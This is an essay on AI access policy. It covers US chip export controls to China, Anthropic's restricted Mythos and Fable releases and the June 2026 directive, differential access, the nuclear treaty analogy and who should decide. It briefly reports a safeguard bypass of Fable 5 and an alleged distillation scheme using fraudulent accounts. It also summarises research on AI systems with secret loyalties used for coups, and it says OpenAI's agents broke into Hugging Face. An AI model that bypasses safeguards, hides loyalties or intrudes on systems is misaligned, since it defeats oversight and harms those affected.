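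Within months, some people in Washington were complaining that BIS was approving sales too slowly, and others that it was approving them too fast. Three people told The Information, for its article *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, that the official in charge had pressed his staff to speed up. But few chips reached China, because its government was restricting imports to help its own chipmakers. The same official told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reports in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

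China approved the first H200 deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's allowance was thought to be up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Around 600,000 more H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter (Financial Express, 2026, *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*). Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of the H200 and related chips in the quarter to late October. On November 17 it announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason (The Straits Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

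Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 comes nearer to a judgement about values. RTÉ reported at the time that companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran already couldn't buy its services. The new rule extended the ban to organisations that companies from such places control, including any they more than half own, wherever those organisations operate. Anthropic's reason, given in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), is that authoritarian governments can compel companies to share data or help intelligence services, whatever the people who work there would prefer. This argument is about institutions, so it should apply to any state with similar powers. Yet two days earlier Anthropic had announced a funding round that included the sovereign wealth fund of Qatar, a monarchy that allows no political parties. The two decisions are compatible, because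 a minority investor doesn't get the model's weights. Still, the rule seems to affect a government's companies only if that government is a rival as well as an autocracy.

When Anthropic released Mythos selectively in 2026, it considered how much depended on each applicant's software. When it widened the programme in June, it estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) adds that each new partner had to meet security requirements, and that the group included power, water and healthcare organisations. According to the Free Press Journal, the countries that gained access included India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. V-Dem classifies India as an autocracy, so a strict democracy test would have excluded it. Plenty of Chinese software also serves more than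 100 million people, but none of the countries named is hostile to the United States. Access therefore depended on need, but only among friendly countries.

The US government's directive of June 12 used the crudest test, nationality. It barred all foreign nationals from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Fable 5 is a version of the same model with strong safeguards for ordinary customers. Anthropic could not check people's nationality as they logged on, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

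Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify flaws in software and, in one case, to show how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including small and old ones, could produce the same demonstration, though Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down. Even if the problem was serious, a rule that treats a nurse in Toronto the same as a Russian spy can't be based on either values or alliance.

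On June 26 the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune (2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and access to both models returned on July 1. The dispute had begun over who was using the model, but it ended with promises about how Anthropic would run it. In return for lifting the controls, the company agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

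Ten days before the directive, an executive order had called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to the strongest models for up to 30 days before release. The framework is for testing what a model can do and does not by itself determine which foreigners may have access to it. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. OpenAI might not have felt entirely free to refuse, because its main competitor's best product had just become unavailable.

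China proposed controls of its own in October, on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. It exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, though rivalry with the United States is probably the bigger reason.

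### How buyers get round the rules

Rules that name countries and companies work best against buyers who don't hide their identity. OpenAI and Google have supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report cited by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. All three parents are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to China's army. The sales were legal because that list mainly limits what the Pentagon may buy, and export law didn't stop the subsidiaries from buying AI services. Google and OpenAI say they allow some such customers in places where they can enforce their terms. Google's terms include a ban on distillation.

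Other buyers lie about who they are. Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude and train its own models on the answers. That is roughly 1,160 exchanges per account, few enough for each to pass as a busy customer. This is one competitor's accusation against another, but if it is right, a stricter list of banned countries would have made no difference.

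Spyware companies learned to get around such lists years ago. The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added spyware to their control list in 2013, but some countries never joined and others enforced the controls loosely. The Atlantic Council's Mythical Beasts project, which mapped the spyware market from 1992 to 2024, found that vendors routinely set up subsidiaries abroad to escape one country's controls. For example, when Israeli export controls limited what the vendor QuaDream could sell in Europe, it reached the European market through a subsidiary outside Israel.

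Ownership checks can fail even when officials carry them out. The Commerce Department approved a company called New Matrix to buy H200 chips. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that New York Times reporters found an empty building at the company's address in a new industrial park near Beijing. Company records tied its owners to an investment firm that the United States had restricted in 2024, and two analysts thought New Matrix might be a front.

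Governments also give up these rules in negotiations. In September 2025, BIS extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which would have closed an obvious gap. After the US and China agreed a trade truce, BIS (2025) suspended the extension for a year.

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import the best chips could often rent them in a data centre in Malaysia. BIS (2026) now requires an exporter to have a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit doesn't apply to systems that recommend products to shoppers or videos to social media users.

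Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers middlemen who train models for such companies. If a data centre won't tell an exporter who owns its customers, the exporter must treat this as a warning sign and resolve the concern before shipping, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Private firms therefore have to do much of the investigating.

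The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned recipients, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. BIS chose these five countries because chips might be diverted through them, a concern that has little to do with how they treat their citizens. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing power fell outside its export rules.

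The Atlantic Council would go further and track people as well as companies, because spyware founders and staff tend to reappear under new company names. This would catch some front companies, but it could also mean tracking an engineer for decades because of a job she took at 23, so such a rule would need a way for her to clear her name.

### Graded access

A seller has options between handing over a model and refusing it. *Asymmetry by Design* (Ee, Covino and colleagues, 2025) proposes "differential access" for AI with hacking abilities, which means arranging access so that defenders gain more than attackers do. Developers would spread low-risk abilities as widely as possible and release riskier ones in a controlled way, to some defenders before others. They would withhold the most dangerous abilities by default, except from a few trusted defenders, who could then prepare before attackers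 had something similar.

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos, follows roughly this plan. Its first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about two months. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards. Defenders therefore have only a short head start, and any flaw found but not repaired by then is as dangerous as before. Anthropic says that checking, reporting and repairing flaws is now the slow part.

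OpenAI admits more people to its own programme, in tiers. Lawfare compares the two programmes and complains that neither company has a concrete plan for using access to improve defences at the organisations that most need it. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* says that federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seem less involved than the big technology firms. Jaya Baloo, a security executive interviewed in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, argues that restricting these models can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. A cloud company with 500 security engineers will get onto a list of trusted partners much sooner than a county hospital with two.

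A developer can also restrict access request by request. Fable 5 has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what a user is asking for. If a request looks like hacking, they block it and a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic deliberately set them to leave a margin for error, so they also block many harmless requests. This frustrates honest programmers, but it affects them equally in every country and doesn't require anyone to judge their governments.

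The most useful distinction is probably between sharing a model's weights and providing a monitored service, which the developer can still withdraw. China's draft controls make a similar distinction. War on the Rocks proposes giving American agencies, infrastructure operators and contractors verified, logged and auditable access to the strongest hacking tools, with fast access in emergencies. Foreign buyers could have a similar arrangement if they accept that an American company may read the logs.

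### One request, five answers

Suppose the health ministry of an autocratic state owns 60 hospitals, and criminals have twice shut down the hospitals' computers and demanded a ransom. The ministry asks an American developer for the weights of a model like Mythos so it can run the model on its own machines, because the country's law forbids sending patients' records abroad.

| Test | If the state is an American ally | If the state is an American rival |
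|---|---|---|
| Alliance | Supply | Refuse |
| Regime type | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ownership | Depends on which owners the rule bars | Refuse |
| Buyer's record | Supply, if the hospitals have a clean record | Supply, if the hospitals have a clean record |
| Intended use | Scan the software, keep the weights | Scan the software, keep the weights |

Under the alliance test, the same 60 hospitals get access in one case and not in the other, although the patients are equally sick in both. Under the regime test, neither state gets access, which leaves the patients exposed to criminals because of a government they didn't choose. Under a rule like Anthropic's, an allied monarchy's hospitals could qualify if the developer serves that country, but a hospital in Singapore with a Chinese parent company couldn't, even if all its patients were Singaporeans.

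The hospitals' record is worth checking, because hospitals can do harm too. In 2017 Human Rights Watch reported that the authorities in Xinjiang were collecting DNA from residents, partly through a programme of free medical check-ups. If this ministry's doctors have done the same for the police, the developer has a reason to refuse that is unrelated to alliances. If they haven't, the ministry would meet the record test and get the weights. That test is too lenient, because the ministry could immediately give the weights to the army.

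Only the use test makes the developer ask what the hospitals need, which is to know where their software is weak. The developer can find this out by running a scanning tool itself, and the privacy law doesn't prevent that because the tool reads code, not medical records. Giving the hospitals the weights would also enable them to attack other people's networks, which no hospital needs to do.

A list of flaws in this ministry's systems would also show how to break into hospitals elsewhere, because hospitals buy most of their software from companies that sell it to those hospitals too. The developer could tell the software's makers first and give the ministry the details only once a repair is ready. The ministry's hospitals would be exposed for a few more weeks, but the ministry would learn little that it could use against anyone who installs the repair.

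A ministry that still insists on having the weights may be planning to misuse them. Or it may want protection for its hospitals that the US government cannot switch off, after seeing a European agency lose its access overnight in June 2026.

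## Who may decide, and whether the same test applies to democracies

A health ministry might want protection for its hospitals that no foreign government can switch off. It could agree that torture is wrong everywhere, admit that its country's police commit it, and still object that the US government has no right to decide how those hospitals defend themselves. Objections like this are about who may judge and whether the judge obeys the same rules. They don't rely on moral relativism, though people often call them relativist.

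### Objections that only sound like relativism

The ministry's objection rests on sovereign equality, the principle in the United Nations Charter that states are equal in law whatever their size or record. A moral realist can accept that principle, because being right about how someone should live doesn't give you authority over him. A doctor who knows for certain that her neighbour drinks too much still has no right to walk into his kitchen and lock the cupboard. But she doesn't have to sell him whisky either, and sovereign equality likewise doesn't entitle any country to another's chips.

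The principle matters more when a government controls what third countries do. The United States applies its export rules to advanced chips made in Taiwan with American tools, although Taiwanese voters had no say in those rules. According to Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 20)* (2026), China's foreign ministry objected in August 2026 to American demands that countries choose between US and Chinese AI, and asked for respect for every nation's "digital sovereignty". Someone who thinks China's political system is much worse than America's could make the same request.

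Others object that people who talk about principle are protecting a business. Transformer reports that the day after attending President Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI war". At the time, Wang ran Scale AI, which sold training data to AI companies and worked for the Pentagon. A realist can distrust him because she thinks there is a truth about how dangerous China is, and that a man with contracts at stake is badly placed to judge it. But his motive doesn't make him wrong, and it is more informative to see whether someone keeps to a principle when it loses him money.

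The complaint about double standards is, if anything, easier for a moral realist to make than for a relativist. If spying on peaceful activists is wrong whatever anyone believes, it is wrong in Italy as well as in Xinjiang, whereas a relativist has to allow that different standards might hold in the two places. But a hypocrite's accusation can still be true, just as a chain smoker can be right that smoking causes cancer. A government can also end a double standard either by restricting itself as well as its rival or by restricting neither, and people who complain of hypocrisy rarely say which they would prefer.

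### Nuclear weapons and "the Other"

The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson studied this double standard in the debate over nuclear weapons. During his fieldwork at Livermore, a Californian laboratory that designs them, someone gave him a pamphlet warning that smaller nations with old grievances might lack the superpowers' restraint. Kenneth Adelman, an official under President Reagan, thought the real danger was that "some miserable Third World country" would use the bomb out of desperation or incivility. In *Orientalism and the Arms Race*, Gusterson (1991) argued that Westerners who talk this way about poorer countries mostly reveal something about themselves. He developed the argument in "Nuclear Weapons and the Other in the Western Imagination", published in 1999, the year after India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons.

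Gusterson examined four reasons that Western officials, experts and journalists gave for keeping nuclear weapons from poor countries, and thought each applied to the United States. Many said that poor countries couldn't afford the weapons and should spend the money on their people. Gusterson replied that the United States had paid for an enormous arsenal while many of its citizens were destitute. Experts also feared that deterrence would be unstable between neighbours like India and Pakistan, whose missiles could reach each other within minutes, leaving no time to check a false alarm. But American and Soviet submarines could also strike within minutes, and both superpowers had false alarms.

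Another argument was that poor countries lacked the technical skill to keep the weapons safe. But in 1966 an American bomber collided with its refuelling plane over Spain and four hydrogen bombs fell, two of which scattered plutonium around the village of Palomares. Critics also said that these countries had unstable politics, with dictators, religious zealots and generals beyond civilian control. The United States has had frightening political moments too. In August 1974, as President Nixon's government collapsed, his defence secretary reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the White House.

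The last two arguments have close parallels in the AI debate. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, yet critics call Chinese laboratories careless. People who ask what Xi Jinping would do with an obedient army of machines should also ask what every future American president would do with one.

However, two countries can have the same fault to very different degrees. In 2004 Abdul Qadeer Khan, the best-known scientist in Pakistan's nuclear programme, confessed to passing weapons technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. No comparable leak has come from Livermore, so the worry about political control wasn't just prejudice. There is also good evidence that full democracies repress their own people less than other states do. Gusterson's comparison works best against claims that nobody has measured, and many claims about how different governments would use powerful AI are still unmeasured.

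Gusterson wanted people to stop talking about maturity and choose openly between three positions: strong countries keep the bomb because it suits them, any country may have it, or nobody should. He did not want more countries to have it.

### How the nuclear treaty handled unequal access

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, combines the first of Gusterson's positions with a promise to move towards the third. Its negotiators used a cutoff date instead of asking which governments were responsible. A member could keep nuclear weapons if it had exploded one before January 1, 1967, which meant the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China (which didn't join until 1992). No plausible test of values would have accepted Mao's China, then in the middle of the Cultural Revolution, and excluded Sweden and Switzerland, which had both considered building a bomb.

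The other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors check. In return, they kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

Most states accepted these unequal terms because they were safer with the treaty than without it. A country that gave up the bomb got some assurance that its neighbours would do the same. Ireland, a small neutral state, had begun campaigning for such an agreement in 1958, so the idea didn't come only from the superpowers. West Germany and Japan could rely on American protection, and most other countries had no realistic prospect of a bomb to give up. Washington and Moscow also pressed states to sign. The treaty originally ran for only 25 years, and any member could leave at three months' notice. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely, and about 190 states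 now belong.

India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In a 1998 article called "Against Nuclear Apartheid", Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister who soon became foreign minister, asked why deterrence should work in the West but not in India. He objected to a permanent division between states that may have the weapon and states that may not. His argument doesn't imply that all moral codes are equally good, and the word "apartheid" is a reproach only if racial discrimination is wrong everywhere.

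The five have kept their side of the bargain only in part. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 today, but none of the five has disarmed and China is building more. In 2008 the United States, which by then wanted India as a partner against China, persuaded the countries that export nuclear technology to agree to sell it to India for civilian use, although India still hadn't signed. Peace Science Digest's *What does Masculinity and East/West thinking have to do with Nuclear Weapons?* summarises a study by Runa Das of how the American and Indian governments discussed nuclear matters after 2001. She found that this talk presented both countries as rational, responsible powers, but also marked India as a non-Western country that might prove irresponsible.

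An AI agreement could avoid insult the way the treaty does, by giving a special status to every state that had trained a model of a certain strength by a certain date, without saying that those states deserved it. But the rest of the nuclear bargain is harder to copy. A power station uses uranium too weakly enriched for a bomb, so inspectors can tell a civilian programme from a military one. The same AI model, however, may be able to find flaws in a hospital's software and attack a power grid. The countries without it would also give up much more than those that renounced the bomb, because AI, unlike a warhead, can help cure diseases and make money. The closest equivalent to a reactor under inspection is a monitored AI service, and states would have more reason to accept one if its owners could not withdraw it on a whim.

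### Rawls's middle line

A cut-off date takes no account of conduct, and a rule that only liberal democracies qualify treats all other governments alike. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the American philosopher John Rawls proposed a middle course, dividing societies mainly by how they behave. Three of his categories matter most here.

Liberal peoples have constitutional democracies. "Decent" peoples don't, but they don't attack others, they respect basic human rights, and they consult the groups in their society before making decisions. Rawls imagined one called Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices but other religions may worship freely. He thought liberal peoples should treat it as an equal and shouldn't use sanctions to make it more liberal. Outlaw states wage war for advantage or violate basic human rights, and other peoples need not tolerate them. Rawls thought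 it necessary to keep some nuclear weapons, partly to stop outlaw states from obtaining and using their own.

If a seller applied Rawls's test to AI, Kazanistan's hospitals would qualify, although the country would do badly on a democracy index. The mass detention of Uyghurs would probably put China among the outlaw states. The United States is an awkward case because, as Rawls noted, it helped overthrow elected governments in Chile, Guatemala and Iran. He treated this as a failing of an imperfect democracy, not as a reason to put the country in another category.

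Many liberals think Rawls is too tolerant. The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan argued that liberals who believe in equal rights for individuals should care about those rights in other countries too, and a woman in a decent society who can never hold high office gains little from her government behaving well abroad. Critics from the other side say his standard for decency is still liberal. In his theory, liberal peoples first work out the rules among themselves, and he then argues that decent peoples would accept them.

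Whether Tan's objection applies to AI access depends on the product. A company that scans Kazanistan's hospital software isn't endorsing the way the country treats women, but one that sells its police a system for monitoring women is taking part in that treatment. The other objection is harder to answer with argument alone, because states like Kazanistan would have to help write the rules.

### What China, India and the public want

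China's responses to Amodei's September 2026 essay made the same kinds of objection. The foreign ministry said that confrontation and "fear-mongering" would only hamper global governance of AI, and that AI should develop openly "for good and for all", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). A Global Times editorial called the essay a Cold War playbook, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’* (2026). The editorial added that excluding China would make a loss of control more likely, which is plausible if exclusion keeps laboratories from hearing about one another's accidents.

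The commerce ministry said the essay was further proof that the United States wanted "technological hegemony". Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, points out that the ministry treated an executive's personal blog post as White House policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with China's open models. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese commentator, complained that Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to widen America's lead over it. Amodei does want both, and he writes in a passage quoted in Business Standard's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". The two aims are compatible, since rivals have often negotiated over weapons while withholding technology from each other, but Beijing will expect something in return.

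China's proposals stress equal access. When the Biden administration divided the world into tiers for chip sales, China's foreign ministry said AI should not become a game for rich countries, the Global Times reported. A month later, the American vice-president, JD Vance, gave a speech in Paris about authoritarian regimes that use AI to control their citizens. The ministry responded that it opposed drawing lines by ideology, according to the Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025).

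In July 2025, a conference in Shanghai adopted an action plan for governing AI and China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on July 29, 2025* (2025). Khaama Press' *China warns against AI “fearmongering,” says rivalry threatens global AI governance* reports that Beijing was still promoting the organisation in 2026, along with cooperation through the United Nations. MIRI, an American research institute that expects uncontrolled superintelligence to be catastrophic, takes such statements fairly seriously. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Premier Li Qiang's call for a global framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible".

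These proposals would give poorer countries more of a voice than an American licensing office does. But China also supports open access only within limits. It has drafted its own export controls and requires companies to get official approval before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public.

Indian writers have worried at least as much about who decides as about which country deserves to lead. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, The Indian Express editorial *Mythos challenge* asked whether a single company or individual should decide who gets early access, and what would happen when China released a similar model. It called for India to help shape the rules, partly because India is one of the biggest markets for AI. A large market gives a country bargaining power, but it is a poor moral argument for a say in the rules, since Nepal's hospitals need protection just as much as India's do.

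The US order of June 2026 that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models made the point more urgent. The Indian Express' *Best of Both Sides* concludes that access has become a privilege Washington can extend or revoke at will. It describes Washington as rationing India's access and Beijing, whose open models are cheap and easy to adopt, as courting India. India also has less reason than the United States to care about slowing the most advanced research. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) said its more immediate concern was spreading the use of AI and managing the consequences. Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, compares India with the United Arab Emirates and finds that most nations can't realistically become fully self-sufficient, but that they don't have to depend on either the United States or China.

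Few people seem to want the United States or China in charge of AI. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. In the median country, 55 percent trusted their own country, 53 percent the European Union, 37 percent the United States and 27 percent China. Trust in one's own country ranged from 89 percent in India to 22 percent in Greece. In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey that year, about three-quarters of respondents across 47 countries wanted international laws on AI.

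Pew asked about regulating AI, not about who should get a model, and it polled nobody in China. Popularity is also weak evidence of competence. Still, an American official who claims to restrict AI on the world's behalf should know that in the typical country surveyed, most people didn't say they trusted the United States even to regulate it.

### The same test at home

In January 2026, Amodei proposed that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that he completely rules out mass surveillance of a country's own people and mass propaganda aimed at them. The US constitution already forbids much of this surveillance, but he thinks AI could create situations that existing law doesn't cover, and suggests new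 legislation or even a constitutional amendment. He is less strict about autonomous weapons because they could help defend a democracy, though he worries that too few people might control them.

The two bans are clear enough to enforce, but the general rule is weaker because its standard depends on how the adversary behaves. If China became more brutal, a democracy could do more without resembling it. The rule also barely covers the treatment of foreigners. Amodei would still let democracies use AI to weaken autocracies from within and to win an "information war" against them. It seems unclear which rules would apply to citizens of neutral countries.

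Anthropic soon had to defend two of these limits against its own government. In February 2026, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused the company of endangering national security. Amodei had refused to back down over his concern that the military could use Anthropic's products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In March the government declared the company a "supply chain risk" under two laws, which let it bar contractors from using Anthropic's Claude models in their work for the Pentagon.

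The courts have split. In August a federal court in California struck down one designation, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the law was about what Anthropic does, not its reasons. Although the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the Pentagon's version of Claude after delivery, the majority thought it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

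That second designation remains in force. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on November 18 the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because since 2018 the full court has reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

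The Pentagon has a reasonable argument. Voters choose the president, nobody elected Amodei, and an army can't easily rely on a product whose maker may decide that an order is improper. Foreign governments have exactly this fear when they ask for a model's weights instead of a service. But the government went beyond looking for another supplier, and the Californian court found that it had punished a critic. As for Anthropic, the dispute is good evidence that its principles aren't only a cover for commerce, because it kept to them against a very large customer. (Its record isn't spotless. The Decoder notes that Claude reaches the government partly through Palantir, whose software US immigration officers use to track down migrants.)

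*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes the worst domestic case, in which someone uses AI to seize power without the usual help from soldiers and officials. It sets out three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace people with AI systems loyal to him personally. A developer could build secret loyalties into systems that an army later installs. Or a few people could have sole use of AI abilities, such as planning strategy or hacking, that nobody else could match. The report considers coups by company executives and generals as well as presidents.

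They want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, outsiders to test it for hidden loyalties, and several independent groups to share access to the strongest systems. The last proposal conflicts with limiting powerful AI to a few trusted groups. Confining the best models to one agency and two companies makes them harder for China to steal, but it also makes a coup at home easier. Allowing Congress, the courts and rival companies to use the same models would reduce the risk of a coup without sending the models abroad.

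A change of government poses a more ordinary danger. A president serves four years, but a surveillance system may work for 20. Suppose each election has a 5 percent chance of producing a leader who would turn the system on his opponents. Over five elections, the chance that at least one such leader takes office is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Approving the system could therefore be a mistake even if the current president can be trusted with it.

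Before the Second World War, Dutch officials kept excellent population records that included religion, for harmless administrative reasons. After 1940 the German occupiers used them to find Jews. In 2021 the Taliban captured American biometric devices and gained access to records on Afghans who had worked with the previous government. Both transfers followed a military defeat, but a new government can also gain full control of a database by winning an election. A democracy that applied the misuse test to itself would therefore ask what the worst leader it might plausibly elect could do with a system. It could also rent a monitored service that ends unless the legislature renews it, which is safer than owning the weights.

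### Who could decide

Amodei counts AI companies among the main dangers, though he admits that this is awkward for a chief executive to say. His reasons, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), are that the companies control large data centres, know best how to use their models, and may be able to influence hundreds of millions of users.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that AI companies should even regulate themselves. He believes Amodei is sincere, but observes that every part of his plan benefits Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the law requires it. He adds that if AI evaluators earned a fifth as much as the engineers beside them, many would soon apply for jobs at the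 company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books until the energy company collapsed in 2001.

Karpf is right about enforcement but overstates how much Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. In the September essay, Amodei asked governments to make other companies accept evaluators too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should set standards in the meantime because passing laws takes time. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation with audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A law could address much of Karpf's objection, provided Anthropic doesn't write it.

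Even a well-regulated company has no obvious authority to decide which foreign countries get powerful AI. The alternatives have problems of their own.

| Who decides | Main advantage | Answers to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company | Knows its model and can act within hours | Owners, customers, its home government | Profits from its own rules, and competitors can undercut them |
| One state | Can enforce a decision by law | Its own citizens, at best | Foreigners have no vote, and the next government can change course |
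| A coalition | Leaves buyers fewer other sellers | Several governments | Tends to excuse its own members |
| An international body | Gives restricted states a say | All its members | Slow, and powerful members can block it |

Who should decide depends on the decision. If an account is being used to attack a hospital's network, the company should close it without waiting for a committee. But the company shouldn't decide, over several years, which countries' researchers can use the best tools for designing medicines. Withholding chips requires laws, and usually cooperation between the few states that make chips and chipmaking machines. A coalition is better than a single state here, because its members can object to one another's favouritism. It would be more legitimate if any country could join by meeting published conditions. India had no such route to recognition as a nuclear-weapon state,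 because the Non-Proliferation Treaty limits that status to countries that tested a weapon before 1967.

An international body would have the best claim to decide for everyone, but it is unlikely to do so soon. If it worked like the UN Security Council, the United States and China could each veto any finding against themselves. It could more realistically begin by checking facts, as nuclear inspectors do, and leave decisions about access to its members. Governments that distrust each other can still agree on narrower measures. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which either country could use regardless of its values.

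Whoever decides, outsiders need a way to check whether the same rule applies to friends and rivals. The decider could publish its criteria before it names any country, and base them on acts, such as spying on journalists, rather than on civilisation. It could then remove the countries' names from the applicants' files and give the files to a second panel. Some files would be easy to recognise, but if the panel kept approving governments that the decider had refused, the decider would have to explain the difference. An applicant should get written reasons and a chance to appeal, and every refusal should lapse unless somebody renews it.

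The decisions made under the test will be better evidence of what it measures than the procedure will. If no ally has ever failed, the test probably measures alliance rather than values. The United States did act against a company from an allied country once, in November 2021, when it put the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group on its Entity List because governments had used the company's product against journalists and activists. It should also apply the test to its own agencies, starting with the immigration service's contract for Paragon's spyware, and let somebody outside the government publish the result.
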